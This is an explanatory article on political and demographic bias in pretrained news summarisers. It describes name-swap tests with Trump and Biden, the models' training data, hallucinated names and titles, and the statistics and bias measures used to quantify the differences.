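# Political bias in pretrained summarisation models: how the names of politicians and parties change a summary

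## How pretrained summarisers work and where a name can affect them

An automatic summariser is a computer program that shortens a document while keeping its main content. Political bias in a summariser can mean several things. The narrowest sense, and the easiest to test, is a systematic difference between summaries of the same content about different politicians or parties. If pairs of news reports are identical except for the president's name, and their summaries differ systematically, the name caused the difference.

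Zhou and Tan (2023), in *Entity-Based Evaluation of Political Bias in Automatic Summarization*, ran this comparison with the names of Donald Trump and Joe Biden and found differences in all four programs they tried: PreSumm, PEGASUS, BART and ProphetNet. These programs date from 2019 and early 2020. Large chat models now do most summarising, but Zhou and Tan left out GPT-3 and its successors because they did not have access to them when the study began. People still download the older programs. Hugging Face, a site that hosts models, has counted 274,709 downloads of one version of PEGASUS in a single month. The older programs are also easy to study, since anyone can run them and their makers described the training text in some detail.

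### Copying sentences and writing new ones

An extractive summariser copies sentences from the source. An abstractive one writes its own.

PreSumm is the extractive program of the four. Liu and Lapata (2019), in *Text Summarization with Pretrained Encoders*, train it to decide whether each sentence of an article belongs in the summary. They start from BERT, a network that turns text into vectors (lists of numbers that represent words in their context), and put a marker before every sentence. The marker's vector represents the sentence, and a final layer converts it into a score between 0 and 1. PreSumm picks the three highest-scoring sentences, skipping any that shares a run of three words with one already picked. It is a useful comparison for the other three programs because it cannot produce a word that is absent from the article, so a change of name can affect its summaries only through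 the choice of sentences.

PEGASUS, BART and ProphetNet are abstractive. Liu and Zhao (2020) give an example in *PEGASUS*, a Google blog post. PEGASUS summarised a BBC article that lists HMS Cumberland, HMS Campbeltown, HMS Chatham and HMS Cornwall, and wrote "four Royal Navy frigates", although the word "four" does not appear in the article.

All three are sequence-to-sequence models, networks in two parts. The encoder reads the source and turns it into vectors. The decoder writes the summary one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. At each step the decoder gives every token in its vocabulary a probability, which depends on the source and on the tokens already written. Qi, Yan and colleagues (2020), in *ProphetNet*, write the probability of a whole summary as a product of these steps:

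$$p(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} p(y_t \mid y_{<t}, x)$$

Here x is the source, y_t is the token at position t, and y_<t is the sequence of tokens generated before it. The simplest way to generate a summary is to take the most probable token at each position. In practice these models use beam search, which extends several partial summaries in parallel (five for BART and ProphetNet) and outputs the one with the best final score.

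The decoder chooses each token based partly on the tokens it has already chosen, so a small change in the source can also affect later parts of the summary. As a hypothetical example, suppose the decoder gives "Biden" a probability of 0.31 as the next token and "the" 0.30. If the article named another politician instead, and that name got 0.29 while "the" stayed at 0.30, a decoder that always picks the most likely token would choose "the", and the rest of the sentence would continue from there.

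The frigate example shows the same thing. Liu and Zhao added and removed ships to see whether PEGASUS could count them. It counted two to five ships correctly but called six "seven". The outputs also changed in a way that Liu and Zhao do not mention. For the original article, PEGASUS wrote that nobody had submitted proposals to preserve the four ships. After they added an invented ship, HMS Google, it wrote that nobody had submitted bids for the sale of five. This is a different claim about the same events, though the only edit was one name added to a list. It is a single example and has nothing to do with politics, but the model processes a politician's name in the same way.

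### Three pretraining tasks

Each abstractive model is trained in two stages. Pretraining uses a very large body of text without human-written summaries, and fine-tuning then uses articles paired with summaries. In pretraining, all three models have to restore text that the training program has hidden or damaged, but what the program hides or damages differs between models.

PEGASUS is trained to write whole sentences that have been deleted from a document. From a report about a bridge, the training program might delete "The governor opened the new bridge on Monday" and have the model write that sentence from the remaining ones. In *PEGASUS*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2019) delete the sentences that most resemble the rest of the document, reasoning that these come closest to a summary. They measure resemblance with ROUGE, a score for how many words or phrases two texts share. In their trials,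 this worked better than deleting random sentences or the opening ones. The missing sentence often can't be worked out from the remaining text. If it contained the only mention of the governor's name, the model can supply the name only from patterns in other documents. Liu and Zhao present this as a benefit, since the task encourages the model to learn "general facts about the world".

BART is trained to restore text with smaller gaps. Lewis, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *BART*, replace short runs of tokens, about three tokens long on average, with a single blank each, whatever the run's length, and shuffle the order of the sentences. "The governor opened the new bridge on Monday" might reach the encoder as "The governor ____ bridge on Monday", and the decoder has to write out the full text, working out how many words are missing and what they are. They hid 30% of the tokens in each document,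 and a blank can cover a title or a surname as easily as a verb.

ProphetNet also fills in hidden runs of text, but in training its decoder predicts two tokens at every step. After "The governor opened" it has to give high probability both to "the" as the next token and to "new" as the one after that. The training loss adds the two errors with equal weight:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\tfrac{1}{2}\sum_{t}\log p(y_t \mid y_{<t}, x) \;-\; \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_{t}\log p(y_{t+1} \mid y_{<t}, x)$$

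When it writes a summary, ProphetNet goes back to predicting one token at a time. Qi and colleagues wanted to stop the model from relying too much on strong local patterns, such as common word pairs, at the expense of the whole text. Zhou and Tan found that ProphetNet's summaries changed the most of the four models', although one might expect it to be less sensitive to names, since a title and a surname are a common word pair.

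### The training text and its dates

| Model | Pretraining text | Size | Dates |
|---|---|---|---|
| PreSumm (through BERT) | Books and English Wikipedia | 16 GB | No later than 2018 |
| BART | The same, plus news, web pages and stories | 160 GB | News crawled September 2016 to February 2019 |
| ProphetNet (large version) | Similar to BART's, with another news collection | 160 GB | Before January 2020 |
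| PEGASUS | C4 (web pages) and HugeNews (news articles) | 750 GB and 3.8 TB | C4 crawled April 2019; HugeNews 2013 to 2019 |

BART was pretrained on a text collection that Liu, Ott and colleagues (2019) put together for *RoBERTa*. The largest part of that collection is 76 GB of news, containing 63 million English articles. Almost half of BART's pretraining data was therefore news crawled from the last weeks of the 2016 US election campaign through Trump's first two years in office.

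PEGASUS was trained on far more text. Of its two training sets, HugeNews holds 1.5 billion articles from sites that range from well-regarded publishers to blogs and high-school newspapers, and C4 holds text from 350 million web pages. Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, sampled a million of C4's addresses and estimated that 92% of the pages date from 2011 to 2019. That estimate is rough because it relies on when the Internet Archive first recorded a page, and the archive had recorded only about 65% of the sample. The original paper trained separate versions of PEGASUS on C4 and on HugeNews, but Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2019), in *Pegasus Models*, say that the updated versions they released used both, mixed in proportion to the number of documents, so about four in five documents were news. Zhou and Tan put PEGASUS's training data at about 46 times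 PreSumm's, a ratio that fits C4 alone. They probably ran one of the updated versions, in which case the model was trained on much more political news than that ratio implies.

Most fine-tuning uses one of two collections of articles with summaries. Zhou and Tan's three abstractive models were all fine-tuned on one of them, CNN/DailyMail, which originated in *Teaching Machines to Read and Comprehend* (Hermann, Kočiský and colleagues, 2015). It contains 93,000 CNN articles from April 2007 to April 2015 and 220,000 Daily Mail articles from June 2010 to April 2015. The summaries are the bullet points that the two outlets publish with their articles.

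Hermann and colleagues built the collection to test reading, and they replaced every name with a code such as "ent212" to stop a model from answering questions from word associations without using the article. For example, a program trained on enough of the Daily Mail will complete "beat breast ____" with "cancer" whatever the story says. A usable summary needs real names, and PEGASUS and ProphetNet used a version of the collection that has them, without the protection the codes gave against word associations.

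For the other collection, XSum, Narayan, Cohen and Lapata gathered 226,711 BBC articles from 2010 to 2017 (*Don't Give Me the Details, Just the Summary!*, 2018). Each article opens with a sentence, usually written by its author, that sums up the story. This sentence becomes the summary and the rest of the article becomes the input (*XL-Sum*, 2021). The summaries are freely worded. About 36% of their distinct words do not occur in the article, compared with 17% for CNN and 17% for the Daily Mail.

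On CNN/DailyMail, copying the first three sentences of the article scores 40.4 on ROUGE-1, which measures single-word overlap with the reference summary, and BART scores 44.2. On XSum, copying the first remaining sentence scores 16.3 and BART scores 45.1. A model fine-tuned on CNN/DailyMail can therefore do well by staying close to the source, while one fine-tuned on XSum has to rephrase.

The dates matter because politicians change jobs.

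| Period | President | Vice-president | Training text from the period |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2007 to January 2009 | George W. Bush | Dick Cheney | The earliest CNN articles |
| January 2009 to January 2017 | Barack Obama | Joe Biden | The rest of CNN/DailyMail; most of XSum; HugeNews from 2013 |
| January 2017 to January 2021 | Donald Trump | Mike Pence | The end of XSum; most of BART's news; HugeNews to 2019 |
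| January 2021 to January 2025 | Joe Biden | Kamala Harris | None |

The CNN/DailyMail articles cover more than six years of Biden's vice-presidency. They end before Trump announced his run for the presidency in June 2015, so he never holds office in them. Any link these models have between Trump and the word "president" must therefore come almost entirely from pretraining. XSum is more recent but covers little of Trump's presidency. According to the counts in *Time-aware Prompting for Text Generation* (2022), 84% of its training articles date from 2015 to 2017, and only a quarter are from 2017, the year he took office. None of the models was trained on text in which Biden was president.

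### Three places where a name can matter

A name can first affect the choice of content. CNN articles in the collection average about 760 words and their summaries 46, so a summary has to omit nearly everything. In PreSumm, a different name changes the sentence vectors and therefore the scores, which may be enough to move a sentence from third place to fourth. The abstractive models have no separate step for choosing content. They omit anything to which the decoder never assigns a high enough probability, and that may include the politician the article is about.

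A name can also change the wording. A summary can attribute the same decision to "Biden", "the president" or "the administration", depending on the probabilities the model assigns to these phrases as it generates the text. All of them may be accurate. A reader who sees only one summary cannot tell that a different name would have led to a different phrase.

The last place a name can affect a summary is in content that the source does not support, which researchers call hallucination. Some hallucinated content is true. Lewis and colleagues ran BART on news published after its pretraining text had been collected, and from a story about "Prime Minister Johnson" it wrote "Boris Johnson". It also wrote that a study of coral reefs had appeared in the journal Science, which the article did not support. Both additions draw on parametric knowledge, which is what a model has stored in its weights during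 training.

When the article and the model's memory agree, nobody can tell which one the model used. Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2023) show this in *Can LMs Generalize to Future Data?* with a version of PEGASUS fine-tuned on CNN/DailyMail. The model gave the correct title when it summarised a 2015 CNN article about Vice President Joe Biden, but it could have taken the title from either source. When it summarised a 2021 article about President Joe Biden signing executive orders, it wrote "Vice President Joe Biden". They call this an outdated hallucination because it was true at an earlier date. A factual hallucination is true when the article appears, as "Boris Johnson" was, and a non-verifiable one has no support at any date.

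Fine-tuning can encourage such additions because it raises the probability of each word in the human-written summary, including words with no basis in the article. XSum has many of these because it removes each article's opening sentence to use as the summary, and journalists often give a person's full name and title there. *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (2020) concludes that hallucination is a problem on XSum and infers that it must also be one for collections with longer summaries. That inference overstates the extent of the problem, at least for old titles. Cheang and colleagues found outdated hallucinations to be far rarer on recent CNN articles, which have longer summaries, than on recent BBC ones. Memorisation may also inflate the models' scores. Dodge and colleagues found 15.49% of XSum's test summaries word for word in C4, so PEGASUS could have been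 trained on them before it was tested.

A model can also insert names from its fine-tuning text into a summary. Zhou and Tan gave PEGASUS a Columbus Dispatch article about a Supreme Court ruling on immigration, and the summary attributed opinions to Ruben Navarrette, whom the article never mentions. Navarrette wrote columns for CNN, so his name probably came from the fine-tuning set.

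## How the effect of a name is measured

Zhou and Tan used the name-replacement test, summarising every article twice, once as it appeared and once with one politician's name replaced by another's. How a result should be interpreted depends on the choice of articles, what counts as a difference and the statistics.

### The test step by step

The articles are US news stories of at most 5,000 words from 2020 and 2021, drawn from the NOW corpus, a large collection of online news. Zhou and Tan kept 157,648 articles that name Trump but not Biden and 85,952 that name Biden but not Trump. An earlier draft of the study, *Characterizing Political Bias in Automatic Summaries* (2023), used 174,307 and 93,933, respectively.

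The test leaves out articles that name both men, because replacing "Trump" with "Biden" in a report of a debate between the two would turn two people into one. It therefore probably omits much of the 2020 campaign coverage, and it can't show which of the two a summary favours when both are in the story.

A program then replaces every form of one name with a form of the other:

| Trump | Biden |
|---|---|
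| Donald Trump, D. Trump | Joe Biden, Joseph Biden, J. Biden |
| Donald J. Trump, Donald John Trump | Joe R. Biden, Joseph R. Biden, Joe Robinette Biden, Joseph Robinette Biden |

Where a form of a name has several counterparts, the program uses the first, so "Donald Trump" becomes "Joe Biden". The replacement is mechanical, so in Zhou and Tan's examples Trump's best-known book becomes "Biden: The Art of the Deal", and one summary mentions a "bidenublican" faction of the Republican party, presumably from "Trumpublican".

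Articles with replaced names can read slightly oddly, which could itself change a summary, whoever the article names. This is a good reason to run the test in both directions. If summarisers simply mentioned people less often in altered articles, Biden would lose mentions when his name replaced Trump's, and Trump would lose them when his name replaced Biden's. The two runs would then disagree about which man the summaries favour. Zhou and Tan report that their two runs never disagree in this way, although some differences appear in only one of them. The runs use separate sets of articles, so their agreement is also a partial replication.

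The researchers also substituted the names of Barack Obama and George W. Bush. A difference between the results for Trump and Biden could come from what the model has learned about either man, and testing more names helps show which.

All four summarisers ran on their default settings. Beam search gives the same output every time for the same input, so one summary of each version is enough, and any difference between the two must come from the replacement. The next step is to count things in each summary:

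| Feature | What the program counts |
|---|---|
| Name | Mentions of the politician |
| Party | "Democrat(s)" and "Democratic", or "Republican(s)" and "GOP" |
| Other politicians | Names of senators, representatives and governors, by party and gender |
| Office | "Vice President" and "administration", with 2020 and 2021 kept apart |
| Assertive verbs | 67 verbs such as "claim" and "allege" |
| Factive verbs | 98 verbs such as "reveal" and "realize", which imply that what follows is true |
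| Report verbs | 180 verbs such as "observed" and "testified" |
| Hedges | 255 expressions such as "maybe" and "apparently" |

Such counts are imprecise. For example, if "apparently" appears more often in summaries about Biden, the count does not show whether Biden was hedging or someone else was hedging about him.

The replacement also slightly changes the length of the summaries, so Zhou and Tan divide each count by the number of words. One mention in a 40-word summary gives 0.025, and one in a 50-word summary gives 0.020. This stops longer summaries from scoring higher just because they have more words, but it also means that a score can change when the number of mentions stays the same.

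### How much a summary changes

For the overall change, Zhou and Tan use a similarity ratio from Python's *difflib*, a standard module for comparing texts:

$$\text{similarity} = \frac{2M}{T}$$

T is the total number of words in the two summaries and M is the number of matches. The score ranges from 0 for summaries with nothing in common to 1 for identical summaries. To find M, the module looks for the longest run of words that both summaries contain, then repeats the search separately in the text to the left and to the right of that run.

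Take a made-up pair. From the original article a model writes "Trump signed the housing bill on Monday", and from the altered one "The Biden administration signed the housing bill". Zhou and Tan first put the original name back where that makes sense, so that the name itself does not count as a change. The altered summary becomes "The Trump administration signed the housing bill". The longest shared run is "signed the housing bill", which is four words. To its left, "Trump" matches as well. To its right, "on Monday" has no counterpart. M is therefore 5 and T is 14:

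$$\frac{2 \times 5}{14} \approx 0.71$$

Without the step of restoring the name, M would be 4 and the similarity 0.57.

The ratio does not measure meaning. If the model had written "On Monday Trump signed the housing bill", the score would also be 0.71, because "on Monday" would come before the shared words in one summary and after them in the other, and so could not be matched. That summary means the same as the original, while the other one attributes the signing to the administration instead of Trump. The ratio can also change with the order in which two texts are compared. In an example from Python's documentation, "tide" and "diet" score 0.25 letter by letter in one order and 0.5 in the other.

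A bigger problem is the lack of a baseline. The frigate example showed that a trivial edit can change what PEGASUS writes, so some of the dissimilarity would presumably appear with any change of name. Such random changes lower the similarity ratio but affect the feature counts much less, because the extra and lost mentions roughly cancel out over many thousands of pairs.

The ratio is still useful for sorting articles. For each abstractive model, Zhou and Tan separated the quarter of articles with the most similar summaries from the quarter with the least similar. At least a quarter of PreSumm's pairs were identical, so for that model they separated every pair that scored below 1 from the rest. They could then look for words that distinguish articles where the name mattered from those where it did not.

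### Which words separate two sets of texts

Words that distinguish one group's language from another's are hard to identify. Monroe, Colaresi and Quinn (2008), in *Fightin’ Words*, test several methods for finding the words that mark a speaker as a Democrat or a Republican, using US Senate speeches about abortion from 1999 and 2000. Subtracting one party's rate of use from the other's puts "to" at the top of the Democratic list and "the" at the top of the Republican one, because small chance variations in the use of very common words can produce the largest gaps. Ratios can instead exaggerate differences in rare words. The odds of a Republican using "April" were 7.4 times those of a Democrat, compared with 5.4 times for "baby" and related words, which are more informative.

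Their remedy is to divide each difference by its uncertainty. Let y be the number of times a word occurs in a set of texts and n the total number of words in that set, with A and B marking the two sets. The log-odds ratio is

$$\delta = \log\frac{y_A+\alpha}{n_A+\alpha_0-y_A-\alpha} \;-\; \log\frac{y_B+\alpha}{n_B+\alpha_0-y_B-\alpha}$$

and the score is

$$z = \frac{\delta}{\sqrt{\dfrac{1}{y_A+\alpha}+\dfrac{1}{y_B+\alpha}}}$$

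α is a small number, such as 0.01, that the method adds to every word's count so that a word missing from one set does not give an infinite ratio. α₀ is the sum of these additions over the whole vocabulary. With this score, the Republican list features words about the baby and the Democratic list features words about women and their right to choose, but a few common words such as "the" and "of" still rank too high.

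Some invented counts show how it works. In the first two rows each set contains 10,000 words, and in the last row 100,000:

| Word | Count in A | Count in B | δ | z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| administration | 60 | 30 | 0.70 | 3.1 |
| veto | 4 | 1 | 1.38 | 1.2 |
| administration, in ten times as much text | 600 | 300 | 0.70 | 9.8 |

"Veto" has the larger log-odds ratio, but five occurrences are too few to rule out chance, and its z-score is below the usual threshold of 1.96. The last row has the same rates of use as the first, but its z-score is three times as high. A z-score therefore depends on both the size of a difference and the amount of text. Zhou and Tan report a z-score of 276 for the word "trump" in one comparison of articles, which is possible only with a very large amount of text.

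The formula also treats the two sets as independent samples, which suits speeches by different senators better than two summaries of one article. Paired summaries share most of their words, so their counts rise and fall together, and the true uncertainty about the difference is smaller than the formula gives. But a word that occurs once in a text is likely to occur again in it, which makes the uncertainty larger. Because of these errors, the scores are safer for ranking words than for judging any one of them.

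### A significant difference can be very small

To decide whether a feature differs between the two names, Zhou and Tan run a paired t-test. They subtract the value for one summary from the value for its partner, which gives one difference per article, and test whether the average difference is zero:

$$t = \frac{\bar{d}}{s_d/\sqrt{n}}$$

The numerator is the mean difference, s_d is the standard deviation of the differences and n is the number of pairs. Their tables show the result as arrows, from one for p below 0.05 to four for p below 10⁻²⁰. Here p is the probability of a difference at least this large if the name had no effect on average. The tables do not show how large the differences are.

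Four arrows look like a large effect, but t grows with the number of articles. A measure of size that does not is d_z, the mean difference divided by the standard deviation of the differences, as *Calculating and reporting effect sizes to facilitate cumulative science* defines it. *A case against default effect sizes in sport and exercise science* gives the conversion, which makes it possible to work backwards from an arrow to the smallest difference that could have produced it:

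$$d_z = \frac{t}{\sqrt{n}} = \frac{9.34}{\sqrt{157{,}648}} \approx 0.024$$

| Arrows | p below | t needed | Smallest d_z, 157,648 Trump articles | Smallest d_z, 85,952 Biden articles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 1.96 | 0.005 | 0.007 |
| 2 | 0.01 | 2.58 | 0.006 | 0.009 |
| 3 | 0.001 | 3.29 | 0.008 | 0.011 |
| 4 | 10⁻²⁰ | 9.34 | 0.024 | 0.032 |

An average difference of about a fortieth of a standard deviation is therefore enough for the highest mark. Suppose that "administration" appears only in the Biden version of 1,850 pairs and only in the Trump version of 1,300, and that the other 154,498 pairs do not differ. Then t is 9.8, which earns four arrows, although the word appears in only 550 more Biden summaries than Trump summaries, or one per 287 articles. The relative difference could still be large if few of the other summaries contain the word, since 1,850 is 42% more than 1,300.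 The arrows show neither the absolute nor the relative size of the difference, so readers need the two counts, or at least the two averages.

Sample size also complicates comparisons between politicians. Zhou and Tan repeated the test with the Senate leaders Mitch McConnell and Chuck Schumer and found weaker differences. Their explanation, that the two senators are less prominent in the news and therefore in the models, may be right, but smaller samples could also produce this result. They had 18,563 articles for McConnell and 10,806 for Schumer, against 174,307 for Trump in the same draft. An effect just large enough for four arrows with Trump's articles would get two with McConnell's and one with Schumer's, even if the models treated all three politicians alike.

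Single arrows deserve the most caution. Testing the four lists of verbs and hedges on four summarisers in two directions makes 32 tests. If names had no effect, about one or two tests would reach p below 0.05 by chance.

### Measures of size, and the problem of skewed news

In *Bias in News Summarization* (2023, revised 2024), Steen and Markert measure how much a summariser's output differs between groups. They study gender and race, but their measures apply to any groups that names can indicate. They expect a summariser to reflect its source without adding to any skew already there, and they begin by showing how easily that skew distorts a measurement.

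News articles mention men more than women, and the size of the gap depends on the subject. In the test articles of the CNN/DailyMail collection, 34% of gendered words such as "she" and "father" are female. The share is 14% in articles about sport and 49% in articles about family. Steen and Markert wrote four simple programs that copy sentences from these articles. "Random" picks three sentences at random, and "Lead" takes the first three. "Topic" takes six random sentences from a sport article, one from a family article and three from any other article. "Sexist" picks the three sentences with the most male words if the article is about sport, and the three with the most female words if it is about family.

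They scored each program by how far its share of male and female words lies from a reference. One common reference is an even split. The other is the share in the source articles. Zero means no bias:

| Articles and reference | Random | Lead | Topic | Sexist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN/DailyMail, even split | 0.15 | 0.12 | 0.26 | 0.02 |
| XSum, even split | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.29 | 0.20 |
| CNN/DailyMail, source | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.14 | 0.10 |
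| XSum, source | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.05 | 0.04 |

The openly sexist program, Sexist, looks the fairest of the four on both collections when the reference is an even split between women and men. Sport articles mention so few women that it can hardly reduce their share, but it greatly raises their share in family articles, so their overall share is close to half. When the source is the reference, Random and Lead no longer look biased, but Topic still scores worse than Sexist, even though it ignores gender and only writes longer summaries about sport.

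Summaries of real Trump articles and real Biden articles would differ even if the summariser ignored names, because the two men did different things in 2020 and 2021. Replacing names in a fixed set of articles avoids this problem, and Steen and Markert do the same for gender. They took 683 articles from the Wall Street Journal and the Xinhua news agency and changed first names, pronouns and titles such as "Mr." and "Ms." to make two sets of 13,660 articles, each with 20 versions of every original. In the first set, half the people in each article are men and half are women, while in the second, everyone in an article has the same gender.

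Their measure of inclusion bias compares how likely people from different groups are to reach the summary. If p_g is the probability that a person of group g who appears in the article also appears in the summary, the score is

$$\text{inclusion bias} = \max_{g,h}\; \frac{p_g/(1-p_g)}{p_h/(1-p_h)} - 1$$

If summaries mention 30% of the men and 25% of the women, the odds are 0.43 and 0.33, and the score is 0.29. Equal treatment gives 0. The score cannot show which group benefits, because the formula always divides the larger odds by the smaller. It also cannot fall below zero, so chance variation gives even a fair summariser a slightly positive score.

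Hallucination bias concerns people whom the summary mentions and the article does not. The score is the distance between the groups' shares of these people and equal shares. With two groups this is simply

$$\text{hallucination bias} = \left|\,\text{share of men} - 0.5\,\right|$$

so it runs from 0 to 0.5. The version of BART fine-tuned on CNN/DailyMail added 238 men and 29 women. Men are 89% of the total, and the score is 0.39.

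Distinguishability is a measure of representation bias, which covers any systematic difference between summaries of similar content about different groups. Steen and Markert take all the summaries of one article's 20 versions. For each summary they compute its average similarity to the others with the same gender, u, and its average similarity to those with the other gender, ū. If u is larger, the summary counts as distinguishable. Over all N summaries,

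$$\text{distinguishability} = \frac{2}{N}\,\#\{\,i : u_i > \bar{u}_i\,\} - 1$$

A score of 0 means that this procedure identifies the gender correctly half the time, no better than chance, and a score of 1 means that it is always right. Before the summaries are compared, names are replaced with markers and pronouns with "they", so that words such as "she" do not reveal the gender.

This measure compares the effect of changing the group with the effect of changing only the name within a group, which the similarity ratio does not do. A political version would put the names of ten Democrats and ten Republicans into each article, one at a time, and test whether the summaries cluster by party.

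### What Steen and Markert found

They tested BART and PEGASUS, each in a version fine-tuned on CNN/DailyMail and one fine-tuned on XSum. They also tested three sizes of Llama 2, a family of chat models that Meta released in 2023. To indicate race, they used first and last names that Americans associate with black or white people. They did not score hallucinations by race, because that would have required a program that guesses people's race from their names.

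| Model | Inclusion, gender | Hallucination, gender | Distinguishability, gender | Inclusion, race | Distinguishability, race |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BART, CNN/DailyMail | 0.02 | 0.39 | 0.22 | 0.01 | 0.16 |
| BART, XSum | 0.02 | 0.37 | 0.24 | 0.17 | 0.21 |
| PEGASUS, CNN/DailyMail | 0.03 | 0.38 | 0.15 | 0.04 | 0.17 |
| PEGASUS, XSum | 0.01 | 0.31 | 0.14 | 0.02 | 0.10 |
| Llama 2, 7 billion parameters | 0.00 | 0.38 | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
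| Llama 2, 13 billion | 0.04 | 0.44 | 0.06 | 0.01 | 0.03 |
| Llama 2, 70 billion | 0.02 | 0.41 | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.02 |

Inclusion bias is close to zero in almost every case. The exception is BART fine-tuned on XSum, which more often mentions people with names associated with black Americans (0.17, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.08 to 0.29). The measure can detect at least some bias, since the middle-sized Llama 2's gender score rose from 0.04 to 0.71 when Steen and Markert told it to focus on the women in the text.

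These scores can be consistent with Zhou and Tan's finding that names affect who gets mentioned. Suppose a politician appears in 50% of summaries under one name and 50.5% under another. The inclusion bias would then be 0.02, a typical value in the table. Over 157,648 pairs, the difference is about 790 summaries, and if the mention appears or disappears in 4% of pairs, t is about 9.9. This effect would be close to zero on Steen and Markert's scale but get four arrows on Zhou and Tan's. Presidents' names may also affect a summary more than unknown people's names do, because a model has learned a lot about presidents and little about a first name from the census.

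The hallucination scores are much higher, and in every model the added people are mostly men. Some are figures from the time of the articles, such as Mikhail Gorbachev. BART and PEGASUS also add journalists from the outlets they were fine-tuned on, as PEGASUS did with Ruben Navarrette. The CNN/DailyMail versions add David Frum and Bob Greene, and the XSum versions add Farai Sevenzo, a BBC contributor. The score doesn't measure how often a model adds people. The XSum version of BART added 1,677 people whose gender the program could identify and the largest Llama 2 added 285, but their scores are similar, at 0.37 and 0.41.

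The older models score higher on distinguishability. A score of 0.24 means that the procedure recognises the gender of the people in the article 62% of the time, compared with about 52% for the largest Llama 2. Quality does not seem to be the cause, since GPT-3.5 rated the relevance of summaries about men and about women almost equally. The most distinguishable cases showed one clear pattern. The XSum version of BART wrote "first woman" or "first female" 23 times, typically about an appointment to a powerful post, and "first man" once. One of these summaries called an executive the first woman in a post at the company, although the article had not mentioned this.

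### What stays the same when the name changes

Neither study changes every reference to a person in an article. Pronouns stay the same, which works for Trump and Biden because both are men. Replacing either man with Kamala Harris would also require changing the pronouns, as Zhou and Tan acknowledge. Titles stay the same too, so "President Trump" in an article from 2020 becomes "President Biden", a title Biden did not yet hold, and a later reference to "the president" is unchanged.

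Biographical details are harder to deal with. In one altered article, Donald Trump is 78 years old and about to be sworn in, lost his wife and infant daughter in a car accident in 1972, and won the election with Kamala Harris. In another, Norma Long worked on Trump's re-election campaign in 1977 and then joined his Senate staff. These details are true of Joe Biden, so a model that has learned them gets conflicting signals about who the article describes. If it relies on the details more than on the name, the test will understate the effect of the name. If the contradiction changes the summary, the test will count that change as an effect of Trump's name, even though any name that didn't fit the details would have caused it.

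Steen and Markert found direct evidence that summarisers respond to such clues. When they changed people's first names in an article but kept the last names, the models sometimes wrote the original first name instead of the new one. When they changed the last names too, the hallucination score of the middle-sized Llama 2 fell from 0.44 to 0.32, though most of the other scores changed little and three rose.

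They also left words such as "chairman" unchanged, which produced phrases like "Chairman Diane Sasser". To see whether this mattered, they corrected such words by hand in 100 articles and concluded that it had no significant effect. But it does appear to affect distinguishability, since the score of the largest Llama 2 rose from 0.08 to 0.28 and the confidence intervals do not overlap. This is probably because the model copies words like "chairwoman" from the article into the summary, which reveals the person's gender. The increase would then come from vocabulary rather than unequal treatment.

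*Analyzing and reducing political bias in large language models*, from the French research institute CEA-List, describes a method that replaces politicians' names and compares the sentiment that language models then find. In *Analyzing Political Bias in LLMs via Target-Oriented Sentiment Classification* (2025), each test sentence has one marked name and a label for the sentiment towards that person. For example, a sentence that calls Angela Merkel "the cork in the bottle" that held back tensions and populist powers in Europe is labelled positive. The effect of a name is much easier to isolate and count with single sentences and a fixed set of labels, partly because a shorter text contains fewer clues to who was originally named. But a sentiment label can't show what a summary of a whole article would leave out.

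## What changes when Trump and Biden are swapped

Zhou and Tan report three main differences. The abstractive models name Trump less often than they name Biden, Obama or Bush in summaries of otherwise identical articles. They write "Vice President" more often when the article names Biden, even in 2021, when he was president. They write "administration" less often when the article names Trump. PreSumm, which only copies sentences, shows some of the same differences.

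The table shows which name led to more of each feature. "Trump articles" originally named Trump, and "Biden articles" originally named Biden. The last three rows come from the draft of the study, because the published version is a short paper with only the first three features.

| Feature | PreSumm | PEGASUS | BART | ProphetNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The politician's name | Biden, in Trump articles only | Biden | Biden | Biden |
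| "Vice President" | Biden | Biden | Biden | Biden |
| "Administration" | Trump, in some comparisons | Biden | Biden | Biden |
| Names of the Republican party | Trump | Trump | No difference | Trump |
| Names of the Democratic party | No difference | No difference | Trump, in Biden articles only | No difference |
| Other politicians | Trump | Trump | No clear difference | No clear difference |

The average differences are available only through the code Zhou and Tan released. With this many articles, even a statistically significant difference may be small.

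### Which summaries change most

PreSumm's summaries change the least when the names are swapped, as one would expect from a program that copies sentences, and ProphetNet's change the most. Zhou and Tan suggest that ProphetNet may encode the largest differences between Trump and Biden. It may also just be less stable in general. Swapping two forms of one man's name, such as "Joe Biden" and "Joseph Biden", would help to test this.

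In the draft, Zhou and Tan also found that summaries changed more when Biden's name replaced Trump's than the other way round. They suggest that articles about Trump may contain more context that brings out differences between the politicians. But the two runs use different articles from different months. Articles naming only Trump became rarer after the inauguration in January 2021, while those naming only Biden became more common. The gap may therefore come from differences in the news during those months.

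Summaries tend to change most when the politician is the focus of the article. The original politician's name is much more common in the quarter of articles whose summaries change most than in the quarter whose summaries change least. Words such as "impeachment" and "infrastructure" are also more common in the first group, while "COVID-19" and "police" are more common in the second. Zhou and Tan conclude that differences in how the models represent the two men emerge as one of them becomes the focus.

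Part of this effect comes from the number of names replaced. Swapping the names changes an article that mentions Trump 20 times in 20 places, compared with one place in an article that mentions him once in passing. More edits would probably change the summary more even if the model had learned nothing about either man. To separate the effect of the number of edits from that of what the model has learned, a study could compare articles with the same number of replaced names, some with the politician as the subject and some with him in the background.

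The main differences persist outside articles about the politicians themselves. In the draft, when Zhou and Tan looked only at articles about COVID-19, Biden was still more likely than Trump to appear by name and with "Vice President". "Administration" was also generally associated with Biden, but not in PEGASUS's summaries of Biden articles from 2020.

### Trump's name appears less often

In both sets of articles, all three abstractive models name the politician more often when he is Biden than when he is Trump. They also name Trump less often than they name Obama or Bush. Zhou and Tan say that this plays down Trump's presence and may skew how readers see an event.

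However, the effect also appears when neither politician is Trump. The study makes 24 comparisons of how often a summary names the politician, six for each model, and 23 of them are significant. The exception is PreSumm when Trump's name replaces Biden's. Biden's results therefore also differ from those of Obama and Bush, and results generally seem to differ between any two presidents.

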